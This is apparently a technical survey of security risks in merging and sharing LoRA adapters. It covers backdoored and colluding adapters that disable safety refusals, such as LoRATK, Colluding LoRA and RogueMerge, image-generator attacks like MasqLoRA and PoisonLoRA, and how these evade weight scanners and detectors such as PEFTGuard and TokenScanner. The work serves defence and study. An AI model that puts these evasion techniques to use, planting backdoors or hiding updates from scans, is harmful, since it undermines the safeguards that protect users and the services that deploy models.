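PEFT merges adapters with the `add_weighted_adapter` function. The table is based on PEFT's documentation and Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods*.

| Option | What it combines | Cross terms | Rank of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Concatenated factors | No | Sum of the ranks |
| `svd` | Products BA | No | Highest rank among the parts, unless the user chooses another |
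| `linear` | A's and B's separately | Yes | Same as the parts |
| `ties`, `dare_linear`, `dare_ties`, `magnitude_prune` | A's and B's separately, after setting some entries to zero | Yes | Same as the parts |
| The same four with `_svd` added | Products BA, after setting some entries to zero | No | As for `svd` |

The default merge method is `svd`, but the documentation's worked example uses `linear`, so anyone who copies it gets cross terms. *LoRA Merging with SVD* reports that cross terms make merged adapters perform worse. Hugging Face recommends trying `cat` first because it usually gives good results.

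The `svd` option can discard part of the combined update. The sum of two rank-16 updates can have 32 directions, and by default the option keeps only the 16 strongest. Suppose a rank-2 benign update has singular values 8 and 6, and a rank-1 backdoor has singular value 1 in an unrelated direction. The merge keeps two directions, so it drops the backdoor. If the backdoor's singular value is 7, the merge keeps it and drops the benign direction with value 6.

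### How merging hides an update from a weight scan

Merging can hide a small malicious update that would be easy to detect on its own. Suppose a backdoor adapter has one direction, with singular value 4, and a benign adapter has singular values 3, 3, 3 and 2. The backdoor's concentration, the largest singular value's share of the total, is 1, the maximum. If the two adapters' directions are perpendicular, concatenating them gives singular values 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and the concentration falls to 0.27, about the same as for the benign adapter alone.

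Merging also scales each adapter by its weight. A weight of 0.3 reduces all of an adapter's singular values to 30% of their original size, so a threshold set on single adapters may no longer suit the merged adapter.

Merging the adapter into the base model removes the separate adapter file. PEFT's `merge_and_unload` function does this without keeping the adapter's weights in memory, while `merge_adapter` lets the user undo the merge later. Someone who downloads only the merged model has to subtract the original base weights to recover ΔW. This requires the exact version of the base model, since subtracting a different one would leave the differences between the two versions in the result.

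Rounding also loses detail. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Smaller changes either vanish or become a full step. These rounding errors add many weak directions to the recovered matrix, so a rank-16 update no longer has exactly 16 non-zero singular values. If the model's maker merged several adapters, subtraction recovers only their sum, which can be split into parts in infinitely many ways.

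### One backdoor in many useful adapters

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first raised the possibility of adding a backdoor to existing adapters without further training. The expanded version, *LoRATK* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), tested this method on a large scale. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse to help.

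Before merging, the backdoor adapters worked almost every time. The table shows results for the merging method the researchers recommend, averaged over the three backdoors and five choices of which matrices the useful adapter modifies.

| Base model and task | Task score before merging | Task score after merging | Attack success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
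| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense reasoning | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B, medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B, coding | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

On reasoning and medical questions, few users would notice the loss. The coding adapters lost more than a fifth of their score, which a user could detect by comparing them with the originals. Some results were also much worse than the averages. When the useful adapter modified only the query and key matrices, Llama's reasoning score fell from 86.7% to 75.4%. The researchers ran each experiment once, so small differences between methods mean little.

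The backdoor depended mainly on the MLP matrices, the same part of the network that Lelle's patching experiment pointed to. In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues removed the MLP updates from a backdoored maths adapter. The attack success rate fell from 92.5% to 35%, and the maths score stayed about the same. When they removed the updates to any one type of attention matrix instead, the attack success rate stayed at 75% or higher. In a later test in *LoRATK*, removing the MLP updates reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%.

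If the useful adapter modifies only the query and value matrices, the recommended method leaves those updates unchanged and adds the backdoor elsewhere. A scanner that reads only the query and value updates, as PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT did in their main tests, would give the merged adapter the same score as the harmless original.

A defender could instead check which matrices the adapter modifies. This could flag an adapter that modifies only the query, value and MLP matrices, since *LoRATK* reports that usually fewer than ten benign adapters for a given base model do so. It would not single out adapters made with the recommended method, which modify every attention and MLP matrix, as do 558 of the 796 LoRA adapters counted for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

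### Trading attack success for stealth

Merging can also make a backdoor harder to trigger by accident. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, CBA, that combines a published adapter with a poisoned version of it. The attacker does not need the original training data. The combined adapter has the same structure as the original, so checking for an unusually high rank would not detect it.

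Giving the poisoned version a larger share makes the backdoor more reliable but raises the false trigger rate, which is how often the backdoor fires without its proper trigger. The attacker can adjust the share after training. Chen and colleagues tested six public adapters, including a medical assistant and one that writes database queries. On four of them, CBA reduced false triggers by 50% to 70% compared with earlier attacks, with similar attack success.

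When a backdoor has fewer false triggers, a defender has fewer chances to notice it in ordinary use. Probes that only resemble the trigger may also be less useful.

### When merging removes a backdoor

Many backdoors do not survive merging. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to train a backdoor into a Llama-3-8B model, so that a trigger word made it output a particular web address. The backdoor worked 100% of the time before merging and 0% afterwards. The success rate of MergeHijacking, an existing attack, also fell from 100% to 0%.

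Simple merges also weakened some backdoors in *LoRATK*. When the researchers merged adapters that modified the same matrices, the backdoor that complied with harmful requests still worked 98% of the time, but the success rate fell to 0.6% for the one that insulted the user and 7.2% for the one that refused to help. Both had been trained to give a single fixed reply, much like the web address in Zhang and colleagues' test.

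The merging weights probably explain much of the remaining difference between the two papers. LoRATK mostly adds a backdoor adapter to one useful adapter, both at full strength. Zhang and colleagues merge four models by default and describe weights of 0.25 to 0.4 as common in practice. In one LoRATK experiment, halving both weights reduced the attack success rate from 91% to 67% and slightly improved the task score. Lower weights can therefore help, but a backdoor that works about two-thirds of the time is still a serious problem.

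### Attacks built to survive merging

An attacker who expects the model to be merged can prepare for it. LoBAM, a 2024 attack designed for image classifiers, uses LoRA to reduce the computing resources needed for training. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to language models and compared it with their own attack, RogueMerge, which trains the backdoor to withstand a range of possible merges. The attacker controls one of the merged models but doesn't know the other models or the merging settings.

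The paper tests six merging algorithms and focuses on four. The table gives the attack success rate for those four, first on the attacker's own task and then on tasks from the other models.

| Merging algorithm | LoBAM, own task | LoBAM, other tasks | RogueMerge, own task | RogueMerge, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (a weighted sum) | 13% | 38.7% | 100% | 99% |
| TIES | 26% | 69.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
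| DELLA | 45% | 73.7% | 100% | 100% |
| AIM | 6% | 25.3% | 100% | 99% |

LoBAM also damaged the model that the attacker contributed. Its score on its advertised task, following instructions, was only 71% of the base model's, so a basic quality test would have rejected it. A clean fine-tuned model scored 226% of the base model's score, and RogueMerge's model scored 232%. Merges that included RogueMerge's model did slightly better on average than clean merges.

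These experiments merged complete models, not adapter files. A LoRA update is added to a weighted sum like any other weight change, but its limited rank restricts the changes an attacker can make. The near-perfect figures are therefore evidence that a backdoor can survive merging, but they are a poor estimate of how often a backdoor in a LoRA adapter would survive.

### Detectors and repairs tested on these attacks

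Zhang and colleagues tried BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs outputs an attacker might want and scores how suspicious they are. The attacker's real target output scored 0.38, below the detection threshold of 0.85. Another tool, GenLLMGuard, did not include the trigger among its top 20 candidates.

Comparing the contributed models with one another also failed to expose a malicious one, because benign models trained for different tasks already differ so much. The researchers measured how much the direction of each model's weight change differed from the others'. A model built to make safety refusals easier to bypass scored 0.963, and benign models scored between 0.963 and 0.980.

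Limiting the size of each weight change worked better. The strictest limit reduced the success rate of RogueMerge's backdoor from 99.3% to 0%, but it also lowered the merged model's average performance from 132% of the base model's to 112%. Zhang and colleagues call this drop prohibitive, which seems too strong, because the model still outperforms the base and is only 11 points below a clean merge without the limit, which scored 123%. A looser limit kept performance at 123%, but the backdoor still worked 40.5% of the time.

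Further training on clean data before merging reduced attack success only to 98.3%. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, reduced it to 59.8%.

The tests in *LoRATK* were less demanding. Backdoored adapters raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 7.88 to 8.16 on average, too small a difference to flag an individual output. The researchers also merged the backdoored adapters with a safety adapter trained to reduce harmful behaviour. Attack success fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for medical adapters and to 98.5% for coding adapters. Neither test shows how well a trained weight scanner such as PEFTGuard would work on merged adapters.

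A newer defence tries to repair the merged model without finding out which part is malicious. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, train one more model to resist backdoors and mix it in. If ΔW is the merged update, D is the defensive one and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the repaired model has the weights

W₀ + (1 − λ)ΔW + λD

With λ at 0.3, everything in the merged update, including the backdoor, shrinks to 70% of its strength. The defensive update is supposed to suppress what remains of the backdoor. To train it, the defender needs a set of clean examples. The method disturbs the model's internal representations of these examples in ways meant to resemble the effect of a trigger, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway.

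The method assumes that mixing the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base should give internal representations close to a mixture of theirs. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on the error proportional to λ(1 − λ) times the squared distance between the two models' weights. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples this limit, which is highest for an equal mixture. They report strong results with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. However, the method is designed for image classifiers and uses visual disturbances, so it would need changes to work on a language model that writes free text.

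### What to do before and after merging

Someone who plans to merge adapters should scan each one first, while its update is still separate. The scan should cover every matrix the adapter modifies, especially the MLP matrices. Behavioural tests also give clearer results on individual adapters than on the merged result.

The easiest merging option to check is `cat`, which creates no cross terms and keeps the two adapters' factors in separate, adjacent blocks of columns and rows. A defender who knows the original ranks can separate the two again. Later compressing the file or rewriting its factors can destroy this structure, so it is better to keep the original files as well, with a record of the exact base model version, the merging option and the weights.

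A user who keeps the original adapters can investigate a suspicious result. If a phrase makes a merge of four adapters misbehave, the user can rebuild the merge four times, leaving out a different adapter each time. If the behaviour disappears only when the medical adapter is missing, that adapter is the main suspect. This is not proof, because some backdoors appear only when adapters are combined.

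The merged adapter needs its own scan, with a threshold set from harmless adapters merged using the same option and similar merge weights. The behavioural tests should include prompts from the task of every adapter in the merge, since LoBAM's backdoor worked more often on the other models' tasks than on the backdoored model's own task.

Someone who downloads an adapter that another person merged usually can't scan the original adapters separately. But LoRATK and CBA both start from adapters that other people have published. If the published adapter is still available, subtracting its update from the merged one leaves mostly what the second author changed. A hub could search for such pairs automatically by comparing each matrix's singular values. If an adapter's query and value updates exactly match another author's, but it also changes the MLP matrices without explanation, it should go straight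 to behavioural testing.

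## Checking adapters that turn harmful only in combination

Scanning adapters one at a time can't reveal a harm that none of them causes alone. An attacker can publish two adapters that each do their advertised job and pass every test individually, but make a model harmful when someone loads them together. The prompt needs no trigger, because combining the adapters is enough to activate the harmful behavior.

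Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, had already hidden an ordinary backdoor this way, which still needed a trigger in the input. The attack succeeded no more often than random guessing before merging, and almost every time afterward. Even the detectors they tried that were given the most information found no backdoor in the separate models.

### How two harmless updates can add up to harm

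When someone loads two adapters, their updates add, but their effects on the model's behaviour do not, because a small change in a score can flip a decision. Suppose that, given a harmful request, the base model scores a refusal 5 points higher than a helpful answer and always picks the higher-scoring response. Each of two adapters reduces this lead by 3. Either adapter alone leaves the refusal ahead by 2, so the model refuses, but both together put it behind by 1, so the model answers.

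The base model gives the same answers with either adapter as it does without one, but a tester who also reads the scores would see the lead fall from 5 to 2.

A threshold inside the network can hide even that. For example, a unit might compute max(0, s − 5), which stays at 0 until the incoming signal s exceeds 5. If the base model gives s = 0 and each adapter adds 3, the output is 0 with either adapter alone and 1 with both. If the later layers use only this output, neither adapter changes any score by itself.

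### Colluding LoRA

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) applies this idea to language models that refuse harmful requests. Ding trained pairs of adapters for Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma2-2B-It. In each pair, one adapter writes in the style of Shakespeare and the other solves maths problems. The training rewarded each adapter for refusing harmful requests when loaded alone, and rewarded the pair for complying when loaded together.

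Ding tested the adapters on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and used two other models, LlamaGuard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, to judge whether the replies were harmful. With only one adapter loaded, the attack success rate stayed close to the base model's and was often 0% on AdvBench. With both loaded, Qwen's rate on AdvBench rose from 0% to 100% according to LlamaGuard 3 and to 91.1% according to HarmBench's classifier. Llama's rate reached 98.2%. The rates on HarmBench were lower, probably because the training requests came from AdvBench.

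Ordinary use showed little sign of a problem. The models wrongly refused between 0.4% and 3.0% of harmless requests, whichever adapters were loaded, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Both adapters also worked for their stated purposes. On Llama, the style adapter reduced perplexity on Shakespearean text from 15.91 to 5.64, and the maths adapter reduced it on maths problems from 3.49 to 2.03.

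To check that merging alone does not switch off refusals, Ding combined each of the two adapters with an unrelated coding adapter. Neither combination switched them off. Someone who tests a colluding adapter alongside a few popular ones would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

Two weight-based defences also missed the attack:

- SafeLoRA compares an adapter's update with a "safety direction", which it gets by subtracting an unaligned model's weights from those of the safety-trained version. The colluding adapters mostly scored between a benign adapter and a harmful one, with no clear gap.
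- PEFTGuard labelled both adapters benign, which is unsurprising because its training set, PADBench, contains no adapters of this kind. In a sense the label was also correct, since neither adapter is harmful alone.

Ding ran both defences on the separate adapters, not on the sum of their updates. SafeLoRA gave its lowest scores to an openly harmful adapter, so it might also give the combined update a low score, but this is untested.

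Each adapter may still leave traces in a model's behaviour when used alone. Ding measured how likely the Llama model was to produce harmful answers and found that each adapter alone moved the model part of the way toward producing them, although refusals remained strong, as in the example where the lead falls from 5 to 2. A tester could compare these probabilities with the base model's, but harmless fine-tuning might shift them too, and Ding did not test whether the comparison works as a detector.

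In the published examples, both adapters also refuse with the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't help with that." This wording is odd for an adapter that explains how to make a sandwich in Shakespearean English, and suggests that somebody trained the refusals separately. An attacker could easily avoid this by varying the wording.

Ding also split the attack across different numbers of adapters. Using two adapters instead of one lowered the average success rate of the separate adapters to the base model's level. A third adapter reduced it slightly more, and a fourth made almost no difference. Since users are less likely to combine more adapters, defenders should probably worry most about pairs and triples.

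### The same attack with complete models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on pairs of complete models in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. They altered one MLP matrix in each model so that averaging the two models would combine the changes into a harmful one. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that produced a harmful reply.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
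|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, separately | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.0% and 1.9% | 25.0% and 21.9% |
| Original models, merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Altered models, separately | 26.3% and 29.0% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 23.1% and 26.2% |
| Altered models, merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

For three of the six models, the rate rose by more than 20 percentage points, although Li and colleagues describe the differences between the original and altered models as minimal. One altered Mistral model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 64.1% to 48.1%. Anyone who compared these models with the originals would have noticed the changes, but Ding's adapters are much better disguised.

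On Llama 3, the rate fell from about 81% with the merged update at full strength to 20% at a strength of 0.4, so a test at one strength is weak evidence about the result at another.

### LoRango

*LoRango* (2026) describes an attack on image generators, whose users often load several adapters at once to combine a subject with a style. The attack uses a Signature adapter, which adds a faint code to the model's internal activity, and a Payload adapter, which contains two parts that normally cancel. The code upsets this balance. For example, if the parts produce 10 and −10 and the code raises the 10 to 14, an effect of 4 remains. The adapters interact only through the model's ordinary computation.

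The researchers tested the attack on two versions of Stable Diffusion and generated 3,000 images for each condition. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each image showed what the attacker wanted.

| Adapters loaded | SDXL | SD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Payload only | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Matching pair | 98.7% | 97.9% |

Clean versions of the adapters, without the hidden parts, scored 0% when loaded separately. The researchers did not publish a success rate for clean pairs, but they did use them as a control. For each of four attacks, they generated images with the attack pair and the clean pair from the same prompts and starting noise, then measured how much the images differed in content, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 0.16 to 0.25 for the pairs, but only 0.008 to 0.013 between a single attack adapter and its clean version. In all four attacks,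 the attack pair's images were also closer on average to the attacker's target than the clean pair's were. The change is therefore not just a result of combining the two styles.

The attack also rarely works when the adapters are mismatched. The 12 wrong pairings of four matching pairs produced the attacker's result in only six of 1,200 cases (0.5%). Loading other adapters as well doesn't reliably stop the attack. With four unrelated adapters added to a matching pair, the success rate was still between 87% and 99%.

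A file check might detect these adapters by their structure. The useful part changes attention matrices, while the hidden part changes MLP matrices in only four to eight layers. This pattern would stand out next to an adapter that changes the same matrices in every layer, although an attacker could disguise it by adding harmless updates elsewhere.

### Why a hub cannot test every combination

A hub with 10,000 adapters for one base model has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 possible pairs, or about 50 million. The number of possible triples is 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 / 6, or about 167 billion. Suppose that each test takes one minute on a graphics card:

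| What the hub tests | Number of tests | Time on one card | Time on 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapters | 10,000 | 1 week | 10 minutes |
| Pairs | 50 million | 95 years | 5 weeks |
| Triples | 167 billion | 317,000 years | 317 years |

Ding calls exhaustive scanning intractable. That is clearly right for triples, but a large company could afford to test all the pairs for one popular base model. Testing new uploads would be expensive, since each one would add 10,000 pairs. Each combination can also be loaded at many strengths, which multiplies the number of tests.

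A user has far fewer combinations to test. Four adapters form only six pairs, four triples and one set of four, and a user who always loads all four together needs to test only that set.

### Testing the set in use

The most useful defence is to test the exact combination of base model, adapters and adapter strengths that will be in use. With the right set loaded, this kind of attack is far easier to expose than an ordinary backdoor, because the tester doesn't have to guess a trigger. If the combined model complies with 91% of harmful requests, it will refuse three in a row less than once in 1,000 tries. Even if it complied with only 30%, there would be a 97% chance of it complying with at least one of ten requests.

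The published attacks are good evidence that such a test would work, since the researchers measured the attacks' success in the same way. But nobody appears to have measured how often the test would wrongly reject harmless combinations of adapters.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) provides some evidence on this point from a related attack, in which adapters become harmful only when the base model is quantized, meaning that its weights have been rounded to save memory. The researchers compared each adapter's behaviour on the quantized model with its behaviour on the full-precision one. Across three attacks and five quantization methods, the comparison detected the malicious adapter every time in 14 of the 15 cases and 99% of the time in the other, and it rejected few benign adapters. These attacks depend on the base model's precision rather than on a second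 adapter, but with either kind of attack, an adapter that passes in one configuration can fail in another.

The same evidence supports **testing refusals after every change**, because an adapter can run safely for months until someone loads its partner. Whenever anyone adds an adapter or changes its strength, the operator can send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and check that it still refuses them. The test is quick but covers only attacks on refusals. It would miss a combination that leaks data, or one that also needs a trigger in the prompt, like the one in *From Purity to Peril*.

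**Allowing only tested combinations** is practical for a service with a fixed collection, though no one seems to have evaluated the idea. The service would record the exact files and strengths it tested and refuse to load any other combination. Twenty adapters form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so at one minute per test, the pairs would take about three hours and the triples 19 hours. Users would lose the freedom to mix adapters, which is much of the appeal of a large collection.

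Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm* recommends another option, **filtering the output**. Some indirect evidence supports this. LlamaGuard 3 classified all of the combined Qwen model's replies to AdvBench requests as harmful, so a filter based on it would have blocked them all. However, Ding used LlamaGuard 3 only to evaluate replies and did not measure how many harmless replies such a filter would block.

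### Comparing the combination with its parts

A tester can also check whether the combined model behaves as the separate adapters predict. Let y₀ be some measurement of the base model, y₁ and y₂ the same measurement with each adapter, and y₁₂ the measurement with both. The part of the result that comes only from combining them is

I = y₁₂ − y₁ − y₂ + y₀

If the adapters' effects add, I is 0. Suppose the base model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and one adapter alone lowers this to 98% and the other to 97%. The expected rate with both is 98 + 97 − 99 = 96%. If the combined model refuses only 5%, I is 5 − 96 = −91 percentage points, which needs an explanation.

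*LoRango* uses this formula to describe its attack but does not test it as a detector. A threshold would have to be based on harmless combinations, because harmless adapters also interfere with one another. *Audit Before You Merge* added four audited public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength. The model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school maths and from 62.8% to 44.5% on coding, with no sign of an attack. Part of that loss came from individual adapters, some of which lowered scores on their own. Halving the adapters' strength brought the maths score back to 70.5%.

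Defective adapters make the interference look worse. When the set included an adapter for the wrong version of Llama and another with almost no effect, the school maths score fell by about 22 points, and the wrong-version adapter caused nearly all of the extra loss. A tester should confirm that every adapter fits the base model before treating a large gap as suspicious.

A large drop in refusals with little loss of other abilities is a more specific warning than a drop in task scores. The harmless merge damaged maths and coding, while Colluding LoRA removed refusals and left general ability almost intact. In Li and colleagues' experiments, merging the original models changed the rate of harmful replies by only a few points.

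### Looking for aligned updates

The evidence so far suggests that updates pointing in similar directions are not much of a warning sign that two adapters are colluding. A reliable sign of this kind would be useful, because a hub could compare 50 million pairs of weight summaries much faster than it could run 50 million tests. *PermDoRA* (2026) combined adapters for different subject areas and found their updates nearly parallel. It attributes interference to the way adapters interact through the model's internal activity, not to overlap between their directions. The benign models in Zhang and colleagues' merging experiments had changed in very different directions, so dissimilar updates are not much of a warning sign either.

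LoRango also suggests comparing specific directions in the two adapters rather than their whole updates. The attack depends on a match between the direction in which the Signature adapter writes its code and the direction to which the Payload adapter responds. A scanner could look for such matches between one adapter's outputs and the other's inputs. This is only an idea so far, and harmless adapters may contain many accidental matches.

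The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes detecting backdoors spread by combining adapters as an open problem. It notes that PEFTGuard detected none of the adapters made with CBA, the attack that blends a published adapter with a poisoned copy.

### Getting users to load the right pair

The attack does nothing unless someone loads the right adapters together. A user who picked two of 10,000 adapters at random would have a one in 50 million chance of choosing a particular pair. The attacker also gains less than it may seem from removing refusals, because anyone who wants an open model without them can fine-tune one directly. The main targets are therefore services that other people run.

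But an attacker can influence which adapters users combine by using the description pages, called model cards, to present the two as a set or to recommend one on the other's page. This would look natural for a character adapter and a lighting-style adapter for an image generator, though it might look odd for a style adapter and a maths adapter. Hosting companies also encourage combining adapters. Replicate's *Working with LoRAs* presents being able to swap multiple adapters in and out as an advantage. Liu and colleagues, who studied the merging of public adapters, found that poor documentation makes it hard to choose among them, which probably makes a clear recommendation more persuasive. Lelle adds that users often do only a quick sanity check before deploying what they have merged.

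The attacker's need to recommend a pair also helps the defender. Both Ding and Promptfoo suggest testing the riskiest combinations first, and Promptfoo singles out those recommended in model cards. If 10,000 model cards each listed two recommended partners, there would be at most 20,000 pairs to test. One graphics card could test them in two weeks, compared with 95 years for all possible pairs. No hub appears to have published the results of such a scan. The scan would also miss pairs that the attacker recommends elsewhere, such as in a forum post or a video tutorial.

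## Scanning adapters for text-to-image models

Most of the detectors described so far are for language models, but image generators also have many adapters. *Customization under Fire* quotes a figure of 868,069 LoRA adapters trained in a month on Civitai, a site where people share image models. These adapters need different scanning methods because many harmless ones behave much like backdoored ones.

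### How an adapter changes an image generator

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion has two main parts. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector. The denoising network starts from random noise and gradually removes it, often over about 30 steps, until a picture remains. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 this network is a U-Net, a design long used for image processing, while newer models such as FLUX use a Transformer. The U-Net takes in the prompt through cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices multiply the text vectors.

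An adapter can modify the text encoder, the denoising network or both. Changes to the text encoder alter how the model represents the prompt, and changes to the denoising network alter the image it generates from that representation. A scanner that checks only one of these components will miss a backdoor in the other.

Both kinds of change are common. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. Of the 13,224 with detailed training records, 49.5% had training that included the text encoder.

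### Why a trigger word proves nothing

People who train an adapter to draw their own dog usually tie the dog to a rare word, such as "sks", so that other prompts still produce other dogs. Civitai lists these trigger words on each adapter's page. Such an adapter fits the two-case definition of a backdoor almost perfectly, since it behaves normally without the word and produces one particular thing with it. Africa and colleagues found a rare trigger word in 12.4% of the adapters with detailed records, and a scanner that treated every rare trigger as an attack would flag all of these.

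A trigger word is a feature if the adapter's author disclosed the word and its effect, and a backdoor otherwise. The weights don't show what the author disclosed, so a person has to compare the words a scanner finds with the adapter's description and look at the images those words produce.

Generated images can also mislead, because the base model may produce the suspicious content without the adapter. *Customization under Fire* includes an attack that makes the word "sportswear" produce a Nike logo. With no adapter loaded, DreamShaper, a popular variant of Stable Diffusion, produced the logo in 13.8% of images for such prompts. A tester should therefore generate images with and without the adapter, using the same prompts and starting noise, and compare how often the suspicious content appears.

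### MasqLoRA

A malicious trigger can also be an ordinary word. In *When LoRA Betrays* (CVPR 2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues presented an attack called MasqLoRA. In their main example, an adapter draws a car when asked for "a car" and a cat when asked for "a cool car". They also used a dog and a plane as targets and generated 5,000 triggered images for each. The average success rate, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL.

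The adapter showed little sign of its backdoor on ordinary prompts. Its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for a benign adapter.

The attack was less reliable in adapters that imitate an artistic style. Across six styles and six kinds of unwanted content, such as gore, the success rate ranged from 75% to 88%. It also fell when several backdoored adapters were in use at once:

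| Backdoored adapters loaded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object adapters | 99.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Style adapters | 81.4% | 77.2% | 68.7% | 65.5% |

Every adapter in these stacks was a MasqLoRA adapter, so the test doesn't show how well one would work when combined with harmless adapters. Image quality also fell. With four style adapters, the CLIP score on ordinary prompts dropped from 30.6 to 23.4, which a user might notice.

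Adding poisoned images to otherwise ordinary LoRA training worked only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Customization under Fire* found that ordinary poisoning almost never worked when 10 of 50 images were poisoned. Lelle, by contrast, backdoored language adapters with only about 25 poisoned examples. Designers of image-adapter scanners should therefore expect attackers who control the whole training procedure.

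### Plugin poisoning

*Customization under Fire* (CCS 2026) describes two attacks, together called PoisonLoRA. In concept hijacking, an ordinary word in the prompt makes the model add a brand's logo or a phishing link to the picture, so victims trigger the backdoor themselves. In task injection, a secret password unlocks prohibited content. Success rates were 86% to 98% for concept hijacking and 85% to 100% for task injection.

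With one adapter, the phishing link appeared in 97.8% of images when the prompt also contained the adapter's advertised trigger word, but in only 10.8% when it didn't. Test prompts should therefore include the advertised word.

In tests of one adapter on Civitai, the logo appeared without its trigger in 8% to 24% of images, depending on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. Using several samplers gives a tester more chances to see hidden content by accident, although the phishing link never appeared this way.

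Switching to another variant of the base model does not protect against these attacks. The researchers made their adapters for DreamShaper, and the attacks still worked 83% to 100% of the time on seven other variants.

The paper tests only LoRA adapters and leaves other add-on modules to future work, though it predicts similar risks there. One such module, a textual inversion file, stores a vector for a new word and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a scanner that reads ΔW can't check it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Sentinel* that attackers have already used textual inversion to plant backdoors.

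### How TokenScanner works

*TokenScanner*, published in September 2026, looks for hidden triggers by measuring how strongly an adapter responds to each token in the text encoder's vocabulary. It works because an adapter tends to respond most strongly to words that appeared often in its training prompts.

Let h be the text vector of the trigger, η the learning rate and δᵢ a column that depends on the error in the i-th training prompt containing the trigger. The corrections from these n prompts pile up along one direction, as described earlier, so the update to a key or value matrix is roughly

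ΔW ≈ −η(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)hᵀ

The response to another word with vector x is ΔWx, which is proportional to hᵀx, so it is largest for words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the trigger's. This depends on the trigger's vector staying similar from prompt to prompt and on the δ's not canceling out.

The scan has five steps:

1. It inserts each token into four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and computes the text vectors.
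2. For the denoising network, it multiplies each vector by the key update and by the value update in every cross-attention layer, then multiplies the lengths of the two results. The token's score is the median over layers and templates.
3. For the text encoder, a token's score is the typical distance by which the adapter moves its vector.
4. It turns the token scores into scores for the whole adapter. For the denoising network, this is the sum of the five highest token scores divided by the sum of the 20 highest. For the text encoder, it is the single highest token score.
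5. It ranks both scores against those of benign adapters that modify the same parts of the model, and keeps the higher ranking. It flags the adapter if this result reaches the 90th percentile of the benign adapters' results.

If the five highest token scores are 10 each and the next 15 are 2 each, the ratio in step 4 is 50/80, or 0.63, which suggests that the adapter has learned something about a few particular words. If all 20 scores are equal, the ratio is 0.25, the lowest possible value.

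The scan generates no images and needs no backdoored examples, only benign adapters for comparison. The researchers used 200, of which 140 were public and 60 were their own. Rewriting B and A without changing their product does not affect the scores.

### What TokenScanner caught

The test set contained 840 backdoored adapters, 120 for each of seven attacks, and 840 popular adapters from public sharing sites. The table compares *TokenScanner*'s results with those of NaviT2I, a detector that inspects single prompts. The researchers gave NaviT2I prompts that already contained the trigger, while *TokenScanner* had to find the trigger itself.

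| Attack | Part modified | Caught by TokenScanner | Trigger in its top five tokens | Caught by NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, objects | Both | 100% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| MasqLoRA, styles | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | Denoising network | 95.8% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| PoisonLoRA, task injection | Denoising network | 100% | 100% | 41.7% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network | 80.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
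| Rickrolling, first version | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Rickrolling, second version | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| All attacks | | 96.6% | 99.4% | 73.1% |

The overall AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.816 for NaviT2I. The trigger ranked first in 89.4% of the backdoored adapters. For multi-token triggers, finding any one token counted as a success.

Scanning takes about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that modifies only the denoising network and 3.4 seconds when the text encoder is included, not counting model loading. *Customization under Fire* instead tested a search for triggers that works by generating images. The search took more than 24 hours per adapter on a data-centre graphics card and never found the exact trigger, though some images for one attack contained fragments that looked like a web address.

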